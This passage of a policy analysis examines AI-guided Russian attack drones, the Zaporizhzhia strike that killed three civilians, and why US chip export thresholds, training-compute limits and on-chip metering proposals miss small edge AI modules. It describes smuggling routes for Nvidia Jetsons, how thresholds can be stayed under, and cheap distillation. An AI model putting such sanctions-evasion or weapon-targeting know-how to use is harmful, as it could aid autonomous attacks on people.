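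That drone also had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, which let a person fly it by video. Ukrainian intelligence said the V2U could search for and select targets on its own, but with the modem it did not always have to. The modem also gave the defenders a connection they could jam or cut off. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no external communications.

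The missing modem is good evidence that nobody was steering the later drones in flight. It doesn't do much to show that they selected their own targets, because a drone without a radio can also fly to coordinates entered before launch. The software is more informative. CSIS says the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, an earlier relative of the small detector described above, which would let it recognise vehicles.

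In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones selected targets and made decisions as a group. But the V2Us intercepted over the following two months still had modems, so a human operator could have redirected the group. The claim that the drones coordinate by recognising markings on each other's wings is even weaker, and CSIS calls it inferential.

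A chip alone is even weaker evidence of AI use. When Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile, it said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI, as Censor.NET reported in *The DIU detected an Nvidia Jetson Orin in the S-71 "Monochrome"*.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026

The Molniya is simpler than the V2U. It is made of foam and plywood, and early versions reportedly cost about $300. With the basic homing system on standard models, a human operator locks onto a target, and the onboard computer keeps the drone on course if the signal fails. Ukraine says that in May 2026 Russia began testing drones over the city of Zaporizhzhia that did not need the operator to pick the final target. On 3 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no control antenna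 had hit a Ukrainian facility.

Three days later, about six drones flew towards the city in a group, none transmitting. The fullest account of what followed is Kramer's New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). According to the Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators he interviewed, human operators had programmed one drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, its software was to choose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

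A drone that someone had sent to blow up a gas station failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near a group of people sheltering there, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, was killed. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died later of their wounds. On this account, they died because the drone navigated badly, and the software probably did not select them as targets.

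The investigators had better evidence than they had for the V2U. The wreckage from this strike and others in the city contained Jetson Orin modules and no antennas, which led Ukrainian commanders to suspect autonomy. Neither fact proves autonomy. A pilot can fly a drone without radio, through a fibre-optic cable, and a drone heading for fixed coordinates needs no pilot. Such a drone could carry a Jetson only to match the terrain, so DroneXL goes too far in arguing that it would have no use for one.

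The contents of the module are much stronger evidence. The module was not encrypted, so the investigators could open the stored terrain images and read code showing which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If the officials described the code correctly, the drone could choose a target by itself, though it is less certain whether it had already done so when it hit the wall.

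The description of the code comes from officials of a country at war, and the public has to take it largely on trust. The Times reporters saw the remains of two other drones that had not exploded and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia confirmed from the pictures were Jetson Orins. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Meduza's article and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) both summarise the Times report, so neither independently confirms it.

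Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Autonomous drones had probably killed people before. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that two years earlier, ten quadcopters were sent towards the front near Bakhmut to destroy whatever they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers.

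Autonomous drones were also only part of the danger to the city. Its acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, told CNN that Russian drones had struck gas stations there 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July and killed four people. That count does not separate drones that chose their own targets from those flown by a pilot or sent to fixed coordinates.

Nobody who wanted to prevent the strike had any of the controls that a model's host would have. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia, though resellers stock it widely, and Nvidia had no account to suspend or request to refuse. Only the Russian military could replace the model, and even it would get no log from a drone that neither transmits nor returns. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes the Russians are using the flights to find and correct the system's mistakes.

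## Why limits on frontier chips and training runs miss these devices

The United States restricts exports of AI chips, but the Jetson Orin modules in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage are too slow for those restrictions to apply. Other US rules, which depend on the buyer and the destination, do cover ordinary electronics bound for Russia. Laws on advanced AI models don't cover such a drone, because they apply only above a certain amount of training compute, and a model small enough to run on an Orin usually needs far less.

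### How fast a chip must be before the US rules apply

The US export rules measure an AI chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the TOPS figure on the maker's datasheet. Multiplying this by the bit length puts different number formats on a common scale, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has the same TPP, 4,800, as one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. The exporter adds up the performance of all the processors on the chip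 and leaves out any speed gained from sparsity.

The controls cover chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also cover some less powerful data-centre chips, depending on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The minimum density is 3.2 for chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 2,400, and 1.6 for those from 2,400 up to 4,800. Without a density test, a maker could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed below 4,800. A chip below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

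The table applies the formula to a data-centre chip and four of the devices described earlier. The H200 figures come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

| Chip or module | Peak rate without sparsity (TOPS) | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 (data centre) | 989.5 at 16 bits | 15,832 | 330% |
| Nvidia Jetson Thor T5000 | 1,035 at 4 bits | 4,140 | 86% |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 138 at 8 bits | About 1,100 | 23% |
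| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super | 33.5 at 8 bits | About 270 | 6% |
| Intel Movidius Myriad 2 | 0.1 at 16 bits | About 1.6 | 0.03% |

The Orin Nano Super reaches about 1/18 of the threshold, and the Myriad 2 about 1/3,000. The density tests don't cover the Myriad 2 either, because they count only the area of chips with fin-shaped or other non-planar transistors, and the Myriad 2, a 28-nanometre chip, has flat ones. Even the AGX Orin is below the 1,600 at which those tests begin, so selling it for data centres would not bring it under the controls.

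Thor, the largest Jetson, comes close to the line and avoids the controls only because of the exemption. Its TPP is 4,140, so its chip would have to measure nearly 2,600 square millimetres to bring its density below 1.6. A standard lithography machine can print only about a third of that area in one exposure. The controls would therefore cover Thor if Nvidia marketed it for data centres.

This result depends on leaving out sparsity. NVIDIA's advertised peak rate, which includes it, would give a TPP of 8,280. The product's export classes are consistent with the lower figure. The distributor Arrow's page, *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit*, lists it under 5A992.c, the same mass-market class as the smaller Jetsons. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Thor Regulatory Compliance and Safety Guide* (2025) puts the car version in 4A994.L, which is also outside the classes for products with controlled chips. A successor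 16% faster would reach 4,800, and exporters would then need a licence for controlled destinations, or one of the licence exceptions available to chips not meant for data centres.

Slower chips still face some export rules. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a lower tier of the US control list started at 8 TOPS when the bureau introduced it. The Orin Nano is well above that threshold, but the tier restricts far fewer sales than the controls on data-centre chips.

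A chip's process node also matters when a contract factory exports it. The factory must presume that a logic chip from the 16/14-nanometre generation or a newer one falls under the controls. An approved designer can overcome the presumption with a datasheet. A factory that packages the chip outside China can do so by attesting that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In November 2026 the bureau removed some of these options for designers in countries that face the licence requirement. A Chinese company may therefore have more trouble getting a robot chip made abroad on an advanced node, however low the chip's TPP. The presumption does not apply to 28-nanometre chips with flat transistors.

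### What changed in November 2026

The thresholds appear unchanged as of December 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the changes that took effect on 19 November, and none alters the TPP or density figures. Most concern who may receive or use the chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, as exports to China already did, with an exception for American companies operating in those five countries.

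The new rule also covers remote use. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies from China, or from another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 758 H200s. This control applies only to chips that already meet the thresholds and to products that contain them, so a warehouse full of Orin boards would not trigger it.

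### How much training a small model needs

For a language model, developers commonly estimate the amount of calculation in training as:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more per parameter, for a total of about six. Training a model with one billion parameters on two trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^22 operations.

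The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The one-billion-parameter model's training compute is about 1/800 of that threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, about the largest model an Orin Nano Super can run, on about 15 trillion tokens. That works out to 7.2 × 10^23 operations, or about 1/14 of the threshold.

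American thresholds are higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed that September, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule also created an export class for the parameters of advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

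An object detector reuses its parameters across each picture, so its training compute is better estimated from the operations needed per picture than from the formula. The small YOLOv7 model takes 14 billion operations to process a picture and about three times as many, or 42 billion, to train on one. Training it on 100,000 pictures, 300 times each, would take about 1.3 × 10^18 operations, roughly one eight-millionth of the EU line. An H200 running at a tenth of its peak rate would finish in under four hours.

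A company that had to rent chips abroad could also stay within the new remote-access limit. It could train the one-billion-parameter model in about 11 hours on 750 H200s running at 40% of their peak rate, which is typical for a large training run. A run of 10^25 operations on the same chips would take more than a year.

A training threshold low enough to cover a vehicle detector would also cover student projects. Regulators would have little chance of finding unreported runs. According to Ansari, neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical means of checking the compute figures developers report, even for the largest models.

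### Meters and off-switches inside chips

Some researchers want to build the controls into the chips. Ansari rates 20 such proposals by readiness, and some of the most ready depend on data-centre features that a drone or factory camera lacks. Cloud companies already keep billing records of who used which chips and for how long. Software trained on data from a computing cluster has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power draw and network traffic, though researchers have not systematically tested it on users who disguise their work. A large training run also uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, whereas an Orin Nano Super at full power uses 0.6, less than many fridges.

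On-chip metering would not need a cloud company. One design spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip calculates. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would add less than 1% to the area of an Nvidia H100, and a smaller chip could use fewer.

The licence is a bigger problem than the space, because a machine that never connects to a network cannot renew its allowance. If the maker loads enough for a working life of five or ten years, the meter hardly restricts the owner. If the maker loads much less, delivery drones and inspection cameras will stop working needlessly.

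Counting operations also gives little information about what a drone is doing. On a half-hour flight, the small YOLOv7 detector needs about 7.6 × 10^14 operations, which an H200 can perform in less than a second. A limit low enough to interrupt that flight would also stop many harmless machines.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes slowing a chip down instead of shutting it off. Ma, Forzani and colleagues simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran a language model's calculations. Cutting a memory resource to one eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, and the extra circuits took up a negligible part of the chip.

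Something would have to trigger the slowdown in a drone. Ma and colleagues suggest a signed command from a trusted authority or a detector inside the chip. A drone without a radio could not receive the command, and the detector would require advances in understanding what a model is doing. Even if triggered, the slowdown might not be enough. An 80% cut would leave the Orin Nano Super with about 6.7 trillion operations a second, roughly 16 times what the small YOLOv7 object detector needs in theory.

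Both the meter and the slowdown mechanism need new circuits, so neither would affect devices already sold. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. A handful of companies could do most of that work for data-centre chips, but chips for devices come from Nvidia, Intel, Rockchip, Hailo and many others, and China has about a third of the world's capacity to make mature-node chips. A buyer who objected to the meter could choose a chip without one.

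Ansari argues that such hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does under international nuclear inspections. This standard is sensible for a data centre that inspectors can visit, but much less useful for a drone in an army's stores, which outsiders probably won't see until it has been wrecked. A cooperative company such as Wing might accept the meter, but aviation regulators would have less need for it there because they can already find Wing and ask what its drones do.

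### Gupta and Reddie on compute as a proxy for weaponization

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, January 2026) argues that compute is the wrong thing to measure. The "mirage" is the belief that national security risks grow with the compute used to train frontier language models. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials settled on compute because chips are easy to count, without first defining the weaponization they wanted to prevent. Cheap, narrow systems can find targets or coordinate drones without much compute. One that costs thousands of dollars and destroys equipment worth millions can matter more in a war than a far larger general-purpose model.

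Gupta and Reddie's most relevant evidence comes from Ukraine, whose military uses models with millions of parameters on Jetson Orins. They describe the Orin as roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. That is right for the AGX Orin by TPP, but the Orin Nano Super is about 59 times less powerful, which strengthens their case. They also describe the models as about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. That overstates the gap, since Renney and colleagues ran language models with half a billion parameters, only about 80 times the size of the small YOLOv7. Their main point holds after both corrections.

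A second example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training detectors to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. It suggests that suitable labelled images may be harder to obtain than a suitable chip. It is weaker evidence of a working weapon, because a detector trained on it might still fail at sea.

Gupta and Reddie also point out that Chinese companies trained two large models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. This is poor evidence that weak chips are enough to train a large model, because DeepSeek reported using Nvidia's H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The original 2022 rule also tested the speed of a chip's connections, so it allowed the H800. The case is good evidence that this threshold was badly drawn. The bureau rewrote the entry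 a year later, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the H800 came under control.

Gupta and Reddie's political argument is that a threshold is easy to bargain away if it isn't tied to a defined harm. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and they meet other conditions. Gupta and Reddie think officials could make such changes so freely because they had never said what evidence of danger would count against doing so.

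One proposal would define weaponization by a user's intention to cause harm or by a system's immediate ability to do so, regardless of compute. The definition also covers systems that create a decisive advantage in conflict or materially help someone achieve these effects. It would not cover a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining to find military targets. That boundary is hard to apply to object detectors, because retraining one can take only a few hours once the labelled pictures exist. Many free detectors already recognise trucks and boats, so a strict reading could cover them without any retraining.

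To apply the definition, a US government centre would continuously test models for dangerous abilities on secure computers. One test might measure how well a model recognises military targets when its sensors are failing. If a dangerous application worked on weaker hardware than expected, the Commerce Department would have to lower its chip threshold.

This could work for a task that needs a cluster of data-centre chips. But for a vehicle detector, the threshold would have to fall from 4,800 to about 270 to cover the Orin Nano Super, and to less than 2 to cover the Myriad 2. Apple rates the AI processor in the iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations a second, about the same as the Orin Nano Super without sparsity. A threshold low enough to cover the weakest useful drone chip would therefore also cover phones. Gupta and Reddie are right that compute is a poor measure of the danger of a small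 drone, but better tests would not make its chip easier to control.

### Other harms and delayed teachers

Officials wrote the compute limits mostly to address other harms. Executive Order 14110 cited the risk that advanced models would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives similar reasons for its November 2026 rule, and adds disinformation and the theft of algorithms. A model that detects vehicles doesn't help with any of these, so a rule can serve its purpose without covering it.

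This defence is only partly right. The bureau's list also includes "advanced conventional weapons", and Gupta and Reddie say the original 2022 controls were an attempt to slow China's military modernisation. Cheap autonomous drones are part of that modernisation, even if officials were thinking mainly of weapons designed with the help of a large model.

Compute limits might still affect small models indirectly, because anything that delays a large teacher model also delays the small models distilled from it. Several strong open-weight teachers come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and the chip controls target companies like these directly.

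Limits on frontier chips and training runs would not delay a detector like the one the V2U reportedly carries, because its builder can train it on pictures labelled by people. The argument that they cause delay is stronger for language models and for models that turn instructions into movement. But once a capable teacher model's parameters are public, training a student model from it takes very little compute.

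Suppose an engineer wants to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's output. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, so generating the text takes about 3 × 10^20 operations. Training the smaller model on it takes about 2 × 10^20 more. DeepSeek reports training R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, more than 6,000 times the computation needed for both of the engineer's steps. A single server with eight H200s, running at a tenth of its peak rate, could do both steps in about a week. The server's total TPP would be about 1% of the new limit on remote access.

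The teacher in this example used about a third of the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations, so the threshold would not have delayed it. Chip controls may have delayed it, but the length of the delay is uncertain. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best closed and open models, but that gap also reflects money, skill and companies' decisions about what to release. Sales of H200s to China would probably shorten any delay. US policy caps these sales at less than half of what Nvidia sells in the US, but the think tank IAPS argues in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that even this amount would dramatically improve China's capabilities.

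An engineer can also distil a closed model by paying for its answers, at least until the host notices and closes the account.

Delaying the teacher model also helps only if the drone's hardware is ready first. GovAI forecasts that most drones will be unable to run models as capable as today's frontier models for at least one to three years. If open models stay about four months behind the frontier, a suitable teacher will probably be available well before a cheap drone can run its student. Delaying the teacher by a few more months would then not delay the drone, because its builder would still be waiting for a better chip.

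## Export controls on parts, training data and models

Export law can forbid the sale of a chip to a drone builder even if the chip falls far below the TPP thresholds, because some rules depend on the buyer and the intended use. Governments can also restrict the labelled images used to train a model, and the finished model itself, but files are much easier to send abroad unnoticed than circuit boards.

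### Who may buy a part, and for what

Export controls can restrict a sale because of what the buyer will do with the product, such as building a missile (end-use controls), or because of who the buyer is (end-user controls). Cremean (2026) classes both as "catch-all" rules, which can cover a product whatever its technical performance. The United States names many restricted buyers in its Entity List, and suppliers need a licence to sell to them. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. This matters for the Orin chips, which Nvidia designs but Samsung manufactures.

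Russia faces tighter restrictions. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, exporters have needed a US licence to send it almost anything on the US control list, including mass-market goods such as Jetsons, and officials normally refuse applications.

The common international standard is weaker. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that catch-all controls can cover unlisted software and technology meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Russia and China can veto any such embargo against themselves. Controls on drone parts for Russia therefore depend on sanctions by the United States, the European Union and their allies, and countries such as Turkey have not joined them.

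The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan share a Common High Priority List of goods they especially want to keep from Russian arms makers. It consists of 50 six-digit customs codes in four tiers, with integrated circuits in the first. Officials can look for countries whose imports under these codes suddenly rise, and EU exporters must generally include a ban on re-export to Russia in their contracts for these goods. But the codes are broad. One covers all processors and controllers, so trade figures don't distinguish a drone's AI processor from a washing machine's controller.

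US rules on whole drones now also depend more on the buyer. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its national security controls on civilian drones, which now apply to flight times above three hours instead of 30 minutes. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), the bureau reasoned that universities already teach the technology behind drones that fly for an hour or more. Russia's V2U flies for up to an hour, so an American civilian drone with the same endurance would not need a licence for most countries. Exports to military buyers in China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela and certain other countries still need one. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* reports that the bureau made the same change for the software and technology behind these drones.

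### How a Jetson reaches a Russian drone

An Nvidia Jetson module can change hands several times before anyone breaks the law. Nvidia supplies a distributor, which may sell the module to a shop or to a firm that builds it into a computer. That computer can then go to a trading company, which sends it to Russia.

The V2U's computer may have taken this kind of route. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* identifies it as an A203 minicomputer from Leetop, a Chinese company. TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer* describes a different Leetop product, the A603 carrier board, and CSIS lists the computer as an Nvidia developer kit. The difference matters to an investigator because Leetop may have a record of who ordered a minicomputer, but a developer kit could have come from any electronics shop.

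TechSpot reports that smugglers relabel Nvidia products as consumer gadgets and send them in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and Turkey. It cites an estimate by US investigators that about $17 million of Nvidia hardware reached Russia by such routes in 2023. That would be enough to buy about 34,000 Orin Nano kits at that year's price of $499. The real number of kits must have been much lower, because the estimate covers all Nvidia hardware and smugglers charge more than the list price.

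Not every Nvidia module found in Russian weapons can have come from stock bought before the company stopped selling to Russia. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* reports that Nvidia ended direct sales to Russia in 2022, a year before it released the module found in the missile.

After Ukraine reported a Jetson in the MS001, a Russian version of the Iranian Shahed drone, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor that broke US export controls. After the missile find, it said that used Jetsons were available from many resellers and that "we cannot track products after they are sold". It still promised "appropriate action" against customers who break the rules, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. In both statements, Nvidia said that it does not design the modules for military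 purposes. The threat to cut off supply gives distributors a reason to be careful, but it does little to deter people who sell used boards online.

Some suppliers will sell parts even to buyers who want them for drones. Nordsint (2026) posed as a customer and tried to order 25,000 kilometres of optical fibre for suicide drones from Hongan Group, a Chinese manufacturer. Hongan's representative was willing to sell but doubted that the company could make so much, because customers were buying fibre "like crazy". Like an onboard AI computer, optical fibre lets a drone work despite jamming, so a builder who can get enough fibre has less need of the computer.

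### The CSIS count of recovered parts

The best public figures on whose parts end up in Russian drones come from Kateryna Bondar at CSIS. She started with a Ukrainian military intelligence database of foreign components from captured and destroyed Russian weapons, which contained more than 5,350 electronic components in January 2026. From these she selected the 705 that came from drones and that an onboard AI system could use to sense, calculate or store data.

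| Type of part | Number | Share from US-headquartered firms | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | Just under 57% | Switzerland over 20%, Netherlands about 8% |
| Memory and storage | 122 | About 69% | All other countries about 31% |
| Sensors | 118 | About 38% | China about 16%, Japan just over 15% |

Chinese companies supplied less than 9% of the total. Ukrainian intelligence said that most of the V2U's foreign components were Chinese. Both can be right, because Bondar left out motors, cables, batteries and many other drone parts.

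A large American share is to be expected in any random collection of electronics, because American companies account for about half of the world's chip sales by value. Chips are also often made outside the country where the company has its headquarters. The large Swiss share, for example, probably consists mostly of chips from STMicroelectronics, whose microcontrollers are common in flight controllers. The company has its head office in Geneva but makes its chips in other countries.

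The count of 465 processors includes every one "theoretically capable" of supporting AI functions. Even a microcontroller can run a tiny model, so many of the 465 may never have run an AI model. CSIS names three drones with Nvidia computers. The V2U and a Shahed-136 had Orin kits, and the ZALA 421-16E had an older Jetson TX2. CSIS acknowledges that open sources cannot establish exactly how much the processors add to autonomy in Russian systems.

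The count also cannot show how many drones carried a given part, when Russia obtained it or who sold it. A chip a Russian firm bought legally in 2019 would count the same as one a smuggler delivered last year. And the wreckage that Ukrainian analysts recover and identify is not a random sample of what Russia builds.

The study is good evidence that sanctions have not kept American electronics out of Russian drones, but much weaker evidence that Russia could not build the drones without those parts.

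### Chinese substitutes and checks on buyers

GovAI says the United States has an advantage in chips for onboard autonomy but that its leverage "is not guaranteed". Nvidia's Jetsons are the most widely fielded of these chips, and Chinese and Russian forces use them too. Rival makers claim higher peak processing speeds, better efficiency or lower prices. A drone builder needs the chip that works most efficiently within the drone's limits on weight and power, which may not be the fastest one.

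A Chinese chip, Rockchip's RK3588, can already replace the Orin Nano Super for running a simple detector. Rockchip rates it at 6 trillion operations a second, in theory about 14 times what the small YOLOv7 detector needs to process 30 pictures a second. Losing access to the Orin Nano Super would be more serious for a model that turns images and instructions into movement, because its peak rate is more than five times the RK3588's, even without sparsity. If Chinese designers could not get new chips made abroad on advanced nodes, they could use 28-nanometre chips from domestic factories, but a detector would then process fewer pictures a second.

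Switching also takes engineering work. Nvidia says more than 3 million developers have built on its robotics software, and a builder who moves to another chip has to convert the model and test it again. This may help explain why Chinese firms supplied so few of the parts in Bondar's count. But an army has to do that work only once and can then copy the result onto every drone. An effective Jetson ban would probably delay Russia's simplest autonomous drones by months and its more ambitious ones by longer.

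Keeping Jetsons out of Russia depends largely on distributors. A careful distributor compares the customer's name and address with the government's lists of restricted parties and asks what the product is for. It also looks for warning signs, such as a new company with no website that orders hundreds of modules. It can then refuse the order or report it.

These checks work best on large orders. If each of the about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones that Russia launched in September 2025 had carried a Jetson, buyers ordering 50 at a time would have needed about 44 orders that month, enough for distributors to see a pattern if they compared records. Someone who wants a few dozen boards can buy them used or from several shops, and distributors are unlikely to notice. Even then, if distributors recorded serial numbers, investigators could trace a module found in wreckage at least as far as the last seller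 that kept accurate records.

Checks and bans can be useful even when some people evade them, because they raise the cost of acquiring what they restrict. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a framework from the American research organisation RAND, assumes that actors weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors have reason to acquire the capability, and enforcement becomes harder even if the rules stay the same. A control that raises the cost deters only those for whom the capability was barely worth acquiring.

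If smuggling doubled the price of a $399 Jetson, equipping 2,200 drones a month would cost about $880,000 more each month, which is trivial for a country at war. An armed group that can afford only a few drones might fly them by hand instead. Sytsma concludes that such controls give governments limited time, which they can extend by choosing enforcement methods that stay affordable as the number of actors grows. Comparing distributors' records by computer might stay affordable in this way, whereas sending an inspector to every buyer would not.

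### Import bans and tariffs

Governments also restrict imports. President Trump imposed tariffs on imported drones in August 2026, on the same day that the United States made its own drones easier to export. DLA Piper reports a rate of 100% on docking stations, certain critical components, and drones that weigh more than 25 kilograms or have thermal cameras. The rate on other drones is 25%. Rates are capped at 15% for products of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and the EU, and at 10% for British products, if practically all of their critical components and technology come from the United States or those allies.

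The stated reasons are dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk that a foreign drone's built-in software will send data abroad in ways its operator cannot control. The Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment for sale, had already gone further in December 2025, when it put foreign-made drones and their critical components on its Covered List. New models now cannot get approval without an exemption, but owners can keep flying the drones they have.

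The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a separate rule for cars in January 2025. From model year 2027, it bans the sale of new passenger cars with connectivity or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia. A similar ban on connectivity hardware begins with model year 2030. The rule does not cover driver assistance such as Ford's BlueCruise, which requires the driver to watch the road. It restricts automated-driving software but not the chips that run it.

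These measures can protect a country from a supplier who might steal data or tamper with an update. They don't stop the same drone or car from being sold elsewhere, and a maker that loses the American market may try harder to sell in other countries. DroneXL (2025) contrasted the attempt to block DJI's drones with the decision to sell H200s to China. These decisions are less inconsistent than they seem, because an import ban protects American buyers, while an export control is supposed to hold back a rival. The import ban is therefore not a reason to expect that the rival will be held back.

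### When a model or dataset needs an export licence

Export control lists treat AI models, training data and algorithms as either software or technology, with a different test for each. Controls cover software if it is listed or was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item, as SIPRI explains. Technology means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as plans, formulae or technical data. It could conceivably include training data and trained models. Controls cover technology only if it is "required" for the controlled item to reach its controlled performance or functions. Software on general retail sale is usually exempt, and so is anything in the public domain.

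None of these rules restricts the small YOLOv7 detector as its developers released it. It recognises everyday things such as trucks and boats, it wasn't designed for a controlled weapon, and anyone can download it. The same exemption helps users of much larger models. CSIS reports that Russian developers adapt open-weight models, including the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use. Officials can't block a sale because the developers simply download the models.

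If a contractor retrains the detector on labelled pictures of warship radars to guide a particular attack drone that is on a control list, the retrained model is probably "specially designed" software, because the contractor modified it for that weapon. The pictures are harder to classify, although a labelled set of warship radars has few peaceful uses. According to SIPRI, raw data does not enable much by itself, but the way developers select, label and arrange it increasingly reflects what they want the model to do.

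Even so, the pictures may not count as "required" technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate their export controls, limits that word to technology "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance, and an exporter could argue that many other sets of pictures would have worked just as well. The general training algorithm would almost certainly stay outside the controls because it has too many other uses. If the contractor put the model on a public website, a later user could claim the public-domain exemption, unless national law had required approval before publication.

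Many cases fall between these two. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US military category for whole drones covers those with at least one feature that a civilian product would not ordinarily have. An official might apply the same test to the labels a detector uses. "Warship radar" would be unusual in a civilian product, but "propane tank", which investigators say the Zaporizhzhia drone could recognise, would also be a sensible label for a company that inspects gas installations.

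Brockmann says that many arms makers collect and label their own data or commission a private dataset, which makes enforcement easier because their orders and instructions can help show what the model is for. Buying a general model off the shelf leaves no such evidence, and controlling every widely useful model would seriously disrupt ordinary trade and research.

Even a clear rule is hard to enforce. The small YOLOv7 is only 12 megabytes, so it can be emailed as an attachment without any customs officer seeing it. Proving the transfer may then depend on digital forensics on the exporter's computers. Some companies and researchers do not realise that they are exporters. Brockmann suggests that governments publish guidance on the two tests and state which uses should trigger controls, possibly including fully autonomous weapons. Governments have not agreed which military uses of AI are dangerous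 enough to deserve especially strict treatment.

The United States has used export controls once to block access to a hosted model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau issued the order because of a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days before the government reversed its decision.

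The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Graylin and Rosenwasser present the release as a response to the ban. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, though the order may have affected the release date and the advertising. The episode does show that an export order can quickly shut off a model its developer hosts. If Anthropic had published the parameters, as Z.ai did, the order would have come too late.

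### RAND's proposal on military training data

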